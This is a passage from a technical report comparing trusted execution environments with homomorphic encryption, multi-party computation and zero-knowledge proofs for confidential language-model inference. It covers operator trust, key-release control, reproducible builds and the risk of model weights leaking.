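| Security updates | The company wants to install them | The company can delay them, though attestation should reveal an old version |
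| Time for the attack | Until the company notices | As long as the company wants |

The second row matters most, because vendors rely on the data centre's physical security to stop the attacks that their hardware does not. This is reasonable against a technician acting alone, since colleagues, locks and cameras make the attack riskier. But physical security gives no protection against the company that employs the guards and owns the cameras. AMD calls the hypervisor "fully untrusted", while ANSSI tells customers not to rely on the technology against an untrusted provider. These statements are compatible because AMD's promise covers only the provider's software, while ANSSI's warning is about the provider itself.

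An operator can become hostile in this sense without bad intentions. DSK gives the example of a provider that has to give a third party physical access to its hardware, or hand over keys or certificates, so that confidential computing no longer has the promised effect. ANSSI likewise says that the technology alone cannot satisfy the section on protection from non-European laws (19.6) in SecNumCloud, its rules for trusted cloud providers.

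The BSI addresses this risk by setting conditions for the operator as well as the hardware. Its separate C3A criteria assess how much control customers keep when they use a cloud. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Criteria enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy (C3A)* (2026) describes them as non-binding. According to heise's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*, they cover whether a provider is subject to non-EU jurisdiction. One criterion requires every employee with logical or physical access to the provider's operating resources to be an EU citizen living in the EU, and a stricter version requires them to live in Germany.

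## The case for cryptography instead of trusted hardware

ANSSI tells customers who fear a hostile operator to choose a provider they trust or buy their own machines. Cryptographers propose instead to send the operator only data it cannot read and have it compute on that data. Keeping the customer's data secret then depends on a mathematical problem being too hard to solve, rather than on a chip, the keys stored in it or the company that made it.

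Basing security on a mathematical problem has some advantages over basing it on a chip. Researchers anywhere can try to solve the problem without special equipment. Physical access to the server does not make the problem easier to solve, whereas someone with physical access and the right tools may be able to extract the signing key from a processor. With cryptography, the manufacturer also has no key to copy or hand over. Systems for encrypted AI usually aim for 128-bit security, which means the best known attack would take about 2^128 steps.

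The main techniques protect different things. Homomorphic encryption hides the user's input from the server. Secure multi-party computation hides the input and can also hide the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs show that the result is correct and hide the weights from the user, but the server still sees the input.

### Computing on encrypted data

With homomorphic encryption, the user's device encrypts the prompt and keeps the only decryption key. The server adds and multiplies ciphertexts, and each operation has the matching effect on the numbers inside them. The server then returns an encrypted answer, which the user's device decrypts.

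Most recent work on language models uses CKKS, a scheme that packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and computes on all of them at once, with small rounding errors. CKKS can only add numbers, multiply them and shift their positions, so the server has to approximate functions such as the exponential. Each multiplication also uses up one of a ciphertext's "levels". When the levels run out, the server has to restore them with a slow operation called a bootstrap.

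In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) measured 368 milliseconds for one bootstrap on an H100 GPU. They ran GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters and needed 1,072 bootstraps per generated token. At that speed, bootstraps account for about 395 of the 544 seconds each token took.

Choosing the next token is also harder under encryption. A normal server picks the token with the highest score and feeds it back into the model. An encrypted system has to do this without revealing the token to the server, so it processes every entry in the vocabulary. Earlier systems sent the scores back to the user's device, which decrypted them, chose a token and encrypted it. Kanpak and Unat found that sending the scores back saves the server only 2.2% of its time per token and keeps the user's device online for hours.

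These systems leave the weights in plaintext on the server. That is fine for a company that runs its model on its own machines, but if the model owner rents the server, the cloud's administrators can copy the weights.

Homomorphic encryption does not let the client check that the server ran the right computation, so researchers usually assume a "semi-honest" server, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can. A dishonest server could run a smaller, cheaper model without the client noticing.

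### Splitting the data between two servers

Secure multi-party computation splits a secret among several servers, ideally owned by organisations that will not collude. For example, two servers can compute a linear layer, the most common operation in a language model, without either seeing the input.

Suppose the layer's weights are *W* = [2 3; 1 5] and the user's input is *x* = (7, 12). The correct output is (2×7 + 3×12, 1×7 + 5×12) = (50, 67). For simplicity, the servers keep only the last two digits of every result.

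The user's device picks two random numbers from 0 to 99, say 58 and 91, and sends them to server A. It sends 49 and 21 to server B, because 58 + 49 = 107 and 91 + 21 = 112, and the last two digits of these sums give the input, 7 and 12. Each server then multiplies its share by *W*.

| | Share of the input | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Server A | (58, 91) | (89, 13) |
| Server B | (49, 21) | (61, 54) |
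| Sum, last two digits | (7, 12) | (50, 67) |

The user's device adds the two output shares and gets the right answer. This works because multiplying a sum by *W* gives the same result as multiplying each part by *W* and adding the results.

The numbers 58 and 91 give server A no information about the input, because each of the 10,000 possible inputs matches exactly one pair that server B could hold. The secrecy of this step does not depend on a hard mathematical problem, so more computing power would not help server A. But if the two servers combine their shares, they can recover the input with two additions.

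Both servers know the weights in this example. A model owner can split the weights in the same way, into *W*<sub>A</sub> and *W*<sub>B</sub>. The output then includes the products *W*<sub>A</sub>*x*<sub>B</sub> and *W*<sub>B</sub>*x*<sub>A</sub>, and neither server has both factors of either product. The servers have to exchange masked messages to compute these products, and again for every non-linear function.

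This communication is the main source of delay. *Comet* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, took over 60 minutes to generate 16 tokens when the servers had a 5-gigabit-per-second connection, with communication taking up more than 90% of that time. *FuseFSS* (2026) describes a two-server system that prepares key material for each inference in advance, so the user doesn't have to wait for that part of the work. The system still assumes semi-honest servers and reveals the shapes of the data they process.

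### Proving that the answer is correct

A provider that uses zero-knowledge proofs first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on a prompt as usual and generates a proof that the committed weights produce the returned answer from that prompt. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), checking such a proof typically takes much less computation than running the model again.

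Random checks make this possible. Suppose a server claims that *C* is the product of two large matrices, *A* and *B*. A verifier can pick a random vector *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes far fewer multiplications than computing *AB* again. If *C* is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems for language models use more complex checks that also keep the matrices secret.

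*FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a system in which the provider commits to its weights at publication, before it knows which random checks it will face. Each proof compares randomly chosen columns of the encoded weights with that commitment, and fresh randomness hides every value that depends on the weights. The provider therefore cannot secretly switch to a cheaper model, and users learn nothing about the weights from the proofs.

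Because the server works on plaintext, a proof does not hide the prompt from the operator, or the weights from a cloud company that rents servers to the model owner. A proof is therefore an alternative to attestation but not to memory encryption.

### What each method asks people to trust

The table compares a TEE with the versions of these techniques that researchers currently use for language models.

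| | TEE | Homomorphic encryption | Two-server computation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be honest | The chip maker, the authors of the code inside and whoever controls access to the rack | The user's device; the server too, if the answer is to be correct | At least one server must refuse to collude, and both must follow the protocol | Nobody for correctness; the operator for the prompt's secrecy |
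| What leaks by design | Sizes and timing of transfers | Prompt length, answer length and model architecture | Shapes of the data | The prompt and answer, to the operator |
| Are wrong results detected? | Partly: attestation identifies the code but does not check its results | No | No | Yes |
| What happens if the assumption fails | The attacker can read or alter the computation | Anyone with the ciphertexts can read the prompts | The servers can reconstruct the input | The provider can forge proofs |
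| Is past data then exposed? | Only if the attacker has old ciphertexts and can recover the keys to them | Yes, if somebody kept the ciphertexts | Yes, if both servers kept their shares | The operator already had the prompts; old proofs might reveal the weights |

The last row does not clearly favour cryptography. An attacker who extracts a processor's signing key can impersonate a TEE in future, but that key alone does not decrypt sessions recorded earlier. A mathematical breakthrough against CKKS would expose every encrypted prompt that a server had saved. This seems much less likely than another hardware attack, but it would affect all users at once, and no firmware update could undo it.

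### What encrypted inference costs

Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count 20 CKKS-based systems that have run language models of up to 8 billion parameters, after earlier surveys had concluded that homomorphic encryption was infeasible for modern models. They warn that the systems are hard to compare because their reported measurements differ. One important distinction is between reading a prompt, when the server processes all the tokens together, and generating an answer one token at a time.

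*Cerium* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B takes 370 seconds to read an encrypted 128-token prompt on one H100, and 241 seconds on a newer B200. Without encryption, the H100 took 0.03 seconds. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the encrypted time to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. The time on one H100 is still about 3,000 times longer than without encryption.

Memory is another obstacle. In *Cerium*'s system, the encoded weights of Llama-3-8B would take up 112 terabytes without compression and 982 gigabytes with it. The same weights take up about 16 gigabytes in the 16-bit format that ordinary servers often use.

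Published times for generating an answer differ even for the same method. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B on one A100, an older GPU. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.16 minutes for its reimplementation of that method on the same type of GPU, although the two papers share three authors. *ROSETTA*'s own method took 5.18 minutes. Both papers add up the times of separate parts of the model instead of timing a complete answer.

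Some systems save time by encrypting less or giving the user's device more to do. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) handles prompts of up to 4,096 tokens but encrypts only the last 128. *CipherGenome* (2026) reports 6.85 seconds for 1,024 tokens with a genomic model on two H100s, apparently because the client computes the non-linear steps. This requires about 9 megabytes of traffic per token, or more than 9 gigabytes in total, which would take over a minute to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

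Proofs have become much faster to generate. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds to prove an inference with Llama-2-7B. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times per parameter and token that are 40 to 64 times shorter than zkLLM's, partly because of a faster GPU. *Sable*'s proofs do not yet hide the weights, but a competing system, FlashProve, hides them with a similar proving time per active parameter.

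Older estimates of proving time need careful reading. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take 18 days. That calculation assumes that an 803-second proof covered one token, but *Sable*'s comparison implies that it covered about 2,000. Proving time also depends on the hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2 small on an ordinary processor.

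| Source | Method | Model | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 0.74 s per prompt token |
| *Cerium* | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | One B200 | 1.9 s per prompt token |
| Yu and colleagues, *Cachemir* | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | 97 s per generated token |
| Yu and colleagues, *ROSETTA* | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | 311 s per generated token |
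| Kanpak and Unat | Homomorphic encryption, user's device offline | GPT-2 small | One H100 | 544 s per generated token |
| *Comet* | Multi-party computation | Llama-2-7B | Connection of 5 gigabits per second | Over 225 s per generated token |
| *Sable* | Proof that does not hide the weights | Qwen2.5-32B | One GPU, faster than an A100 | About 0.015 to 0.024 s per token, added to normal inference |
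| Schambach and colleagues | TEE | A small Llama model | H200 | 35 to 63% added to normal inference |

Several of these per-token figures are simple conversions of published totals. The TEE figure is at the high end of published results, but even a 63% overhead would only raise *Cerium*'s unencrypted time on an H100 from 0.03 to about 0.05 seconds.

### The reply from TEE advocates, and the answer to it

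Advocates of TEEs reply that a method thousands of times slower is no alternative for a chatbot. At 5.18 minutes per token, an answer of 200 tokens would take more than 17 hours. The largest models run under CKKS are also small by current standards, and a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would need far more memory and computation.

TEEs are already in use at scale. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) lists Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing as services that run language models in TEEs or similar environments. In a review of encrypted AI, Trivedi (2026) calls TEEs the only approach in production today. A user who waits for homomorphic encryption will probably send prompts to an unprotected server in the meantime, which is worse than using an imperfect TEE.

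TEE advocates can also point out that cryptography does not remove the need for trust. A user of homomorphic encryption has to trust the device that encrypts the prompt and the app that runs on it. If the AI provider also writes the app, a malicious update could send the provider the plaintext. Two-server systems depend on their operators' promise not to collude, which offers little protection if both servers are in the same company's data centre or if one court can order both operators to hand over their shares.

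Implementations can fail too. Because CKKS is approximate, its decrypted results contain small errors, and an attacker who sees them may be able to recover the secret key. Kanpak and Unat avoid this by ensuring that the client never returns a decrypted result to the server. An app that sent decrypted answers back to the provider, perhaps as customer feedback, could break that condition without anyone noticing.

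These objections narrow the difference between the two approaches but do not eliminate it. A user can choose a different app or device more easily than a different processor in someone else's data centre. Research such as TDXRay has also shown that memory access patterns in TEEs reveal information about a prompt, a weakness that homomorphic encryption avoids. In Kanpak and Unat's system, the order of operations and the memory addresses depend only on public values such as the prompt's length, so observing them reveals nothing about the prompt's contents.

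### Hybrids that limit the damage from a broken TEE

A system can use cryptography for part of a computation and a TEE for the rest. Google has done this to learn how software performs across millions of phones without seeing any one person's data.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes an earlier Google system that relies on TEEs. Phones encrypt their data, and a key service inside a TEE lets only approved processing steps decrypt it. Those steps also run in TEEs, but they work on plaintext, so someone who broke into the right TEE could read individual users' data.

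*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a newer Google design for computing totals. In simplified form, each phone adds a secret key to its value and sends the result in a single message. The server adds up the messages to get the sum of all the values and keys. If it then learns only the total of the keys, it can work out the total of the values but none of the individual ones. Small committees of phones hold the information needed to recover the total, and random noise limits what the total reveals about any one person.

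This protocol runs inside a TEE, mainly to prove that Google is running the published code. An attacker who broke the TEE would still not find individual values in the server's memory. The attacker would probably also need to corrupt enough committee members to unlock individual messages, so this design again relies on an assumption about collusion. Gascón and Raykova say that researchers will keep finding side channels in TEEs and that data should stay safe even when a TEE fails.

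The protocol requires less trust than a TEE-based system but is less flexible, because it only computes sums and a language model requires much more than addition. Google's earlier TEE-based system can run a language model on the data before adding up the results. TEEs can also be simpler for the people who supply the data. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) notes that even for a sum, a TEE requires less work from each device than multi-party computation does.

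Designers of a hybrid system for language models have to choose which component to stop trusting. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe Bifrost, in which the GPU receives only ciphertext while a TEE on the main processor handles non-linear functions and replaces slow bootstraps. One version, which also processes the prompt inside the TEE, produced the first token 15 to 53 times faster than a fully homomorphic system on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It protects the prompt from a compromised GPU, but an attacker who broke the processor's TEE could still read it.

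Two-server computation could limit that damage further. If each server ran in a TEE from a different manufacturer, an attacker who broke only one TEE would get random-looking shares. The servers would still have to exchange as much data as before, so the computation would be far too slow for most chatbots.

### What would settle the choice

For some small tasks, homomorphic encryption may already be the better choice. With it, You et al. ran BERT-Base, a small model often used to classify text, in 15 seconds on one H100. *Cerium* suggests uses such as assessing a patient's genetic risk or searching a law firm's documents, where a delay of seconds matters much less than a leak. A hospital with a few hundred records to classify could accept the computing time more easily than a company answering millions of questions.

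For chatbots, the gap between encrypted and ordinary inference would have to shrink by a factor of hundreds. The time to process a 128-token prompt on one H100 fell by a factor of about four between *Cerium* and *TurboFHE*, which appeared roughly a year apart. If that pace continued, encrypted inference would take less than ten times as long as ordinary inference in about four years. This is a guess from two data points, and it assumes that generating answers speeds up at least as quickly.

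A security failure in the hardware could decide the choice between trusted hardware and cryptography sooner. The most damaging failure would be an easy attack that works from the hypervisor on fully updated machines and that firmware updates cannot fix. TEEs would then offer little protection even against a rogue administrator, and customers with sensitive data would have to choose between slow cryptography and machines they control. An attack that requires opening the server would matter mainly to customers who regard the provider itself as the adversary.

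Current homomorphic encryption systems leave the model weights in plaintext on the server, so making them more efficient would not protect the weights of an owner who rents servers. To protect the weights with cryptography, the owner would have to split them between servers that do not collude. Faster GPUs would speed this up only a little, because communication between the servers takes up most of the time.

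## Model owners, data owners and operators as one another's adversaries

The model and the data in an AI service often belong to different organisations, and each organisation may want protection from the other as well as from the operator. Cryptography that hides both the model and the data is still far too slow for large models, so in practice the two organisations would have to share a TEE.

In principle, parties who distrust each other can use a TEE to compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) gives the classic example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program and run it in a TEE. Each checks the attestation report and sends in a balance, and the program outputs who is richer and shuts down. This works because both millionaires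 can read and understand the whole program. The program that runs an AI model is much larger, and one party usually writes it and may want to keep some of it secret.

### What each party wants hidden

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the model owner, the data owner and the operator each treat the other two as possible attackers.

| Party | What it wants hidden, and from whom | What it must still trust |
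|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Weights and architecture, from the operator and the data owner | The chip makers, the program in the TEE, and anyone who can change the rules for releasing the weights' key |
| Data owner | Prompts, records and answers, from the operator and the model owner | The chip makers, the program in the TEE, and the application that passes on its prompts |
| Operator | Nothing of its own, but it wants to show that it cannot see the others' secrets | The chip makers and the program in the TEE, because a leak would break its promise to customers |

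Many systems protect either the model's weights or the user's data, but not both. An ordinary online service protects the weights by keeping them on servers the developer controls, but the developer receives every prompt. A customer that downloads an open model and runs it privately protects its data, but anyone can copy the weights. NVIDIA presents confidential computing as a way to protect both the weights and the data.

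NVIDIA's table of roles shows how much the confidentiality of prompts and outputs depends on the model provider. The table covers seven parties, including the application's developer and the authority that runs the key-release service, and lists what each controls and what the others do not trust it with. The model provider controls the contents of the VM image. The others do not trust it with the customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs, but the list does not mention prompts. NVIDIA says elsewhere that the model provider does not see inputs or outputs. That is true only if the provider's image is not malicious, because NVIDIA excludes malicious images from its threat model.

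### Who builds the program

Suppose a hospital wants to use a company's proprietary model to summarise patient records on a server rented from a cloud provider. The program in the TEE has to decrypt both the records and the weights, so it can leak either.

In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model company builds the image. It could add a few lines of code that send every record to the company, and attestation would not reveal this. The report would give the program's correct measurement, which would match the reference value the company gave the hospital. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that when the code is secret, a customer learns only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE".

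The hospital can reduce this risk by letting the VM connect only to the hospital's own systems and the key-release service. But in NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*, the model provider runs the key-release service or hires someone to run it, so the one remaining outside connection may lead to the model provider, which should not see the records. Closing that connection once the VM has its key, before the hospital sends any records, would be safer.

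If the hospital builds the image instead, the program could copy the decrypted weights to the hospital's storage. The model company can refuse to release the key to an image it has not approved, just as the hospital can refuse to send records to one. Refusing protects either party only if it can tell what the image does. An image that leaks records exposes those it has processed so far, while a single leak of the weights gives away the whole model.

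Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that if any one party controls the build, the others lose their assurance. In their design, the program is a loader that contains no secrets and can run many models. The weights and architecture arrive later as encrypted data, so everyone can inspect the program without learning anything valuable.

This does not suit a company that treats its serving software as a trade secret. NVIDIA says the parties can instead agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network connections and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's code. It adds that high-assurance deployments may still need source reviews or outside audits. The hospital in this example probably needs one, because a signature shows who supplied a file but not what the file does.

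### Checking the program without trusting its builder

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to make the source code available. The model owner and the operator can share it only with each other, so the hospital has to trust what they say about it. Or they can publish it, so that the hospital or an expert it hires can read it. In both cases, the program that runs might differ from the source code.

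Reproducible builds solve this problem. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets an identical file, so each party can calculate the expected measurement for itself. Trask and colleagues note that one person who rebuilds the program and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. However, a reproducible build does not show that the source is safe, and if everyone used the same tampered compiler, they would all get the same bad result.

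Few projects have reproducible builds. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 TEE deployments, most of them for SGX. Only 27 offered both source code and a reference to compare it with. The researchers reproduced seven from public instructions and three more after the developers supplied missing details, such as the folder in which the official build ran. Some projects were impossible to reproduce. Confidential versions of the web server NGINX and the database MongoDB created a new certificate during every build, which changed the measurement.

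The academic prototypes in the sample have less reason to support outside verification, but only 12% of the other projects were reproducible. The failures mostly had mundane causes. Seven non-academic projects used tools designed to keep every build input the same, and three of them were reproducible. Only one of the 12 developers interviewed treated reproducibility as a priority.

When a build is not reproducible, experts can use binary-analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, but this requires judgement and could miss a small, deliberate flaw. An outside auditor could instead read the secret code and vouch for it. The hospital would then have to trust the auditor, who would need to repeat at least part of the work after each update.

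Imamura proposes using TEEs to replace some of that trust. One TEE compiles the secret source and signs a statement linking it to the finished program's measurement. Another runs agreed tests on the same source and signs the results. The hospital could then confirm that the running program came from source that passed the tests, without seeing the source. *Kettle* (2026) describes a similar way to compile secret code, in which the code's owner checks the build machine's attestation before sending anything.

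The value of this depends on the tests. Imamura's prototype runs only a syntax check and a security scanner on Python scripts, which would give little assurance if a company were deliberately hiding a leak. A developer could also run many tests and show only the favourable results, so Imamura advises customers to specify which tests they require. He also recommends that a neutral party host the machines, because someone with physical access might be able to forge the signed statements.

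Another approach is to restrict where the program can send data, so that the data owner needs to trust it less. In *Sharing is caring*, Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) built MICA, a firmware extension for Arm CCA. Each party specifies which channels its TEE may use and where the TEEs connected to it may pass data on. The model company's program could then run in a TEE that can send data only to a TEE the hospital controls. Verifying a group of two TEEs took 246 milliseconds. MICA does not stop a program from signalling secrets through its timing, and the prototype works only on Arm CCA.

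Trask and colleagues tested mutual secrecy with a commercial model. AI evaluators want to keep their test questions from the developer, because questions that end up in training data make later scores unreliable. The researchers ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a confidential VM with an H100 GPU on Google Cloud. The questions came from a private safety benchmark. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, encrypted them and decrypted the answers.

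Their design lets each party redact parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions that cannot send data out. But Gemini relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not reproduce the VM's operating system exactly, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Google was therefore the model owner, the operator and the verifier. The trial, whose authors include many Google employees, shows such an evaluation is practical, but AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways.

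### Who controls the keys

Even if all parties approve the program, whoever controls the key-release service can defeat the scheme. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud provider. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key-release policy to allow access, and decrypts them without having to attack the TEE.

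A cloud provider that holds the keys could do the same, so in the hospital example the model company would have to trust it with the weights. The records may be safer, because the hospital can encrypt them to a public key in the VM's attestation report so that only that VM can decrypt them. If the hospital instead uses a key held in the cloud provider's service, the provider could release that key to a program of its own, and the genuine VM would still pass attestation because nothing is wrong with it.

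The model company could run the key service on its own machine. It would then have to secure the machine and its connections, and check attestation reports correctly. NVIDIA's flow uses an "on-prem" key service. If "on-prem" means on the customer's premises, the model company also has to trust that the machine can resist tampering by the customer's staff.

A third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so the key never leaves it. Some TEEs have no permanent storage for secrets, so a key held only in their memory disappears when they shut down. Somebody must also decide which future versions of the program may use the key. An engineer who can approve updates alone could approve one that leaks the weights.

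A company that wants to protect model weights from its own staff has to treat its administrators as potential adversaries, much like the cloud provider's. RAND defines five security levels for model weights, and the top two are meant to withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, these two levels require a TEE with protection against physical attacks, a key that the TEE generates and stores, and audited code.

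Training normally leaves an unencrypted copy of the weights on the developer's machines, so protecting the weights only during inference would not be enough. The developer can secure those machines and destroy the copy after encrypting the weights, but staff may have a chance to steal it first. Training the model inside a TEE would remove that opportunity. It would still be sensible to require several people to approve any change to the program or the key policy.

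### Secrets that leave in the answers

A TEE has to output the model's answers, which can reveal information about the model. *From Models to Services* (2026) distinguishes attacks that recover a model's parameters from attacks that use its answers to train a cheaper imitation.

Parameters can leak through the last step of a language model. The model represents the text so far as a list of *d* numbers, then multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to give every entry in its vocabulary a score. Suppose a tiny model has *d* = 2, so its list is (*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>), and the three words in its vocabulary get the scores *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>. A user who sees the scores (2, 3, 5), (4, 1, 5) and (0, 6, 6) can notice that the third score is always the sum of the first two, and infer that only two hidden numbers produce all three scores.

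The same reasoning reveals *d* for a large model, because its vocabulary is usually much bigger than *d*. *JudgeStealer* (2026) cites an attack that recovers the whole final matrix. *Let Them Steal* (2026) reports that Carlini and colleagues (2024) showed partial extraction from commercial models is feasible with moderate access. The final matrix is a small part of a large model, and recovering it is harder if the service returns text without scores.

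Imitation is probably the greater commercial threat, because a copy can be useful without the same weights. *Let Them Steal* also cites an imitation that beat the original on some benchmarks. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that these attacks use many queries that each look plausible, so providers need to monitor traffic over time.

Confidential computing makes that monitoring harder because the model company cannot read the hospital's prompts. The company could run a detector inside the TEE that sends out only an alarm, but the hospital would have to check that the alarm did not carry patient data. Limiting the number of queries is simpler and does not require anyone to read them.

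The hospital faces a similar problem if it lets the company train the model on its records. A TEE can protect the records during training, but a language model can memorise passages from its training data and repeat them to later users. The hospital could keep the retrained model for its own use or insist on a training method that limits memorisation. If it allows no training, it can check that the program cannot store records or update the weights.

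### Evidence that would satisfy all three

The hospital and the model company both need to see the source of every component that handles unencrypted prompts, answers or weights. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires all such components to be inside the attested boundary. Each party should be able to verify the attestation report without relying on any of the others, and to have someone of its choice rebuild the program. If part of the code has to stay secret, they need technical limits on where that code can send data and an audit by someone they both trust.

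The hospital also needs a complete list of the VM's outgoing connections and a promise that the program will not change without its approval. The model company needs to know who can edit the key-release policy. It also needs a log that records every key release and that those people cannot alter. The cloud provider can use the same evidence to show that it cannot see either party's secrets, as long as it does not control the keys. All three must still trust the chip makers, and the hospital and the model company must also trust whoever can open the server.

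Making a build reproducible need not be expensive. One developer told Wilde and colleagues that it took one employee five or six weeks. A hospital probably lacks the skills to rebuild the program on its own, but several hospitals could share the cost of an independent expert. Weak demand may be a bigger obstacle. Another developer said that customers think reproducibility is important until they learn what verifying a build involves, and then decide that a checkbox is enough.

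## How much hardware and software stays trusted

Vendors and cloud companies often describe the TCB of a confidential VM as small. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) write that TDX gives customers a "minimized" TCB. They work for Google, which rents out TDX machines, and did the review with Intel.

We can test the description by listing the layers of a real system. Schambach and colleagues ran theirs on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and an NVIDIA H200 GPU. Inside the server's TDX confidential VM, which runs Ubuntu Linux, NVIDIA's Triton inference server uses the company's TensorRT-LLM software to run a Llama model. The table below covers that system as a public cloud would probably host it, with the provider's own virtual firmware (the code that starts the VM) and virtual TPM (a simulated security chip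 that records which software the VM has started).

| Layer | Author | Approximate size | Can outsiders read the source? | Does attestation cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor and microcode | Intel | Unknown outside Intel | No | By version number |
| MCHECK, the platform check | Intel | Unknown outside Intel | No | Probably through the microcode's version number |
| Two loaders | Intel | Probably small, with one task each | Google's reviewers could | By version number |
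| TDX module | Intel | At least 34,862 lines | Yes | By version number |
| Quoting enclave | Intel | Probably small | Yes | Indirectly: Intel certifies its signing key |
| Virtual firmware | Usually the cloud provider | Varies | Often not | Yes, as the VM's first code |
| Virtual TPM | Usually the cloud provider | Varies | Usually not | Not if it runs outside the VM |
| Guest kernel | Linux developers and Ubuntu | Tens of millions of lines in full, of which one build uses a fraction | Yes | Only if the startup records include it |
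| GPU driver | NVIDIA | Large | Partly | Version identified in the GPU's own report |
| GPU and its firmware | NVIDIA | Unknown outside NVIDIA | No | Yes, against NVIDIA's reference values |
| Inference server and libraries | NVIDIA and many open-source projects | Large | Partly: Triton is open, TensorRT is not | Usually not |

The first five layers work in sequence. When the server starts, a microcode update triggers MCHECK, which checks that the firmware has correctly set up the memory reserved for TDX and that all processor cores have compatible features. The first loader then verifies and starts the second, which verifies and starts the TDX module. The module creates the VM and keeps the hypervisor out of it.

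When the VM needs an attestation report, the TDX module produces a local version. The quoting enclave, which runs on the host outside the VM, signs it so that a remote customer can verify it. The quoting enclave is an SGX enclave, so a TDX VM also depends on SGX. A customer who chooses TDX because researchers have found so many flaws in SGX is therefore still exposed to some of them.

Version numbers in the report let the customer refuse a machine with outdated firmware. Intel raises a component's number when it fixes a vulnerability in that component, so the number does not reflect undiscovered flaws.

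### Smaller than a hypervisor, but hard to check

The TDX module is the only layer in the table with a firm line count. According to Swidowski and colleagues, version 1.5 added 34,862 lines to version 1.0. Of these, 8,034 define metadata, processor settings and tables for moving VMs between machines, leaving 26,828 lines of other code. That is still tiny compared with the host software the module replaces as a trusted component, since many cloud hypervisors are built on Linux, whose full source runs to tens of millions of lines. Proponents are therefore right that the customer trusts much less of the provider's code.

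The module is smaller than a hypervisor but still too large to check. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need almost nine 40-hour weeks just to read the added lines. One reading would not be enough, because some flaws appear only when a hostile hypervisor calls the module's functions in an unexpected order. After Google had reviewed version 1.0 and Microsoft had reviewed version 1.5, Swidowski's team of five still found five vulnerabilities, with Intel's help and a test machine.

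Although well resourced, their review also examined only one of the table's eleven layers in depth. They looked only briefly at the loaders and excluded the quoting enclave and the software inside the VM. They could not review MCHECK because its source was unavailable, and they describe it as undocumented and complex.

Version 1.5 can also add to the components the customer must trust, because it supports live migration, in which the provider moves a running VM to another server, for example to replace faulty hardware. Normally the two servers' hypervisors copy the VM's memory, but under TDX they must not be able to read it, so each server runs an additional confidential VM, called a migration TD. The two migration TDs check each other's platform against a policy and exchange the keys that protect the data in transit. The customer's VM takes no part in this and does not detect the move. If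 the provider can migrate the VM, the customer has to trust the migration TDs and the Intel components of every server that the policy allows. Google's team did not review the migration TD because it was not ready.

The guest kernel is the largest trusted component whose code the customer can read. Schambach and colleagues ran Ubuntu on both the host and the guest. TDX removes the host's copy of Linux from the TCB but leaves the guest's copy in it. The customer can at least choose the guest kernel's version, remove unneeded drivers and install fixes on its own schedule.

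An SGX enclave avoids this problem because the operating system stays outside it. ANSSI found that some clouds let customers control all the code in an enclave, but none let them control all the code in a confidential VM. However, many companies avoid rewriting their applications by using a "library OS", a layer that imitates an operating system inside the enclave. ANSSI says this cancels the benefit of a smaller TCB, and that the layer is often unverified third-party code. Enclaves also don't support GPUs, so they are impractical for running large language models.

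Schambach and colleagues get some of an enclave's advantages inside a confidential VM by releasing keys only to a measured application. Their system needs an extra module in the guest kernel to measure the application, and a separate attestation service in its own TEE. With this design, the customer has to trust fewer people, but the TCB contains more code.

### How the provider's software gets back in

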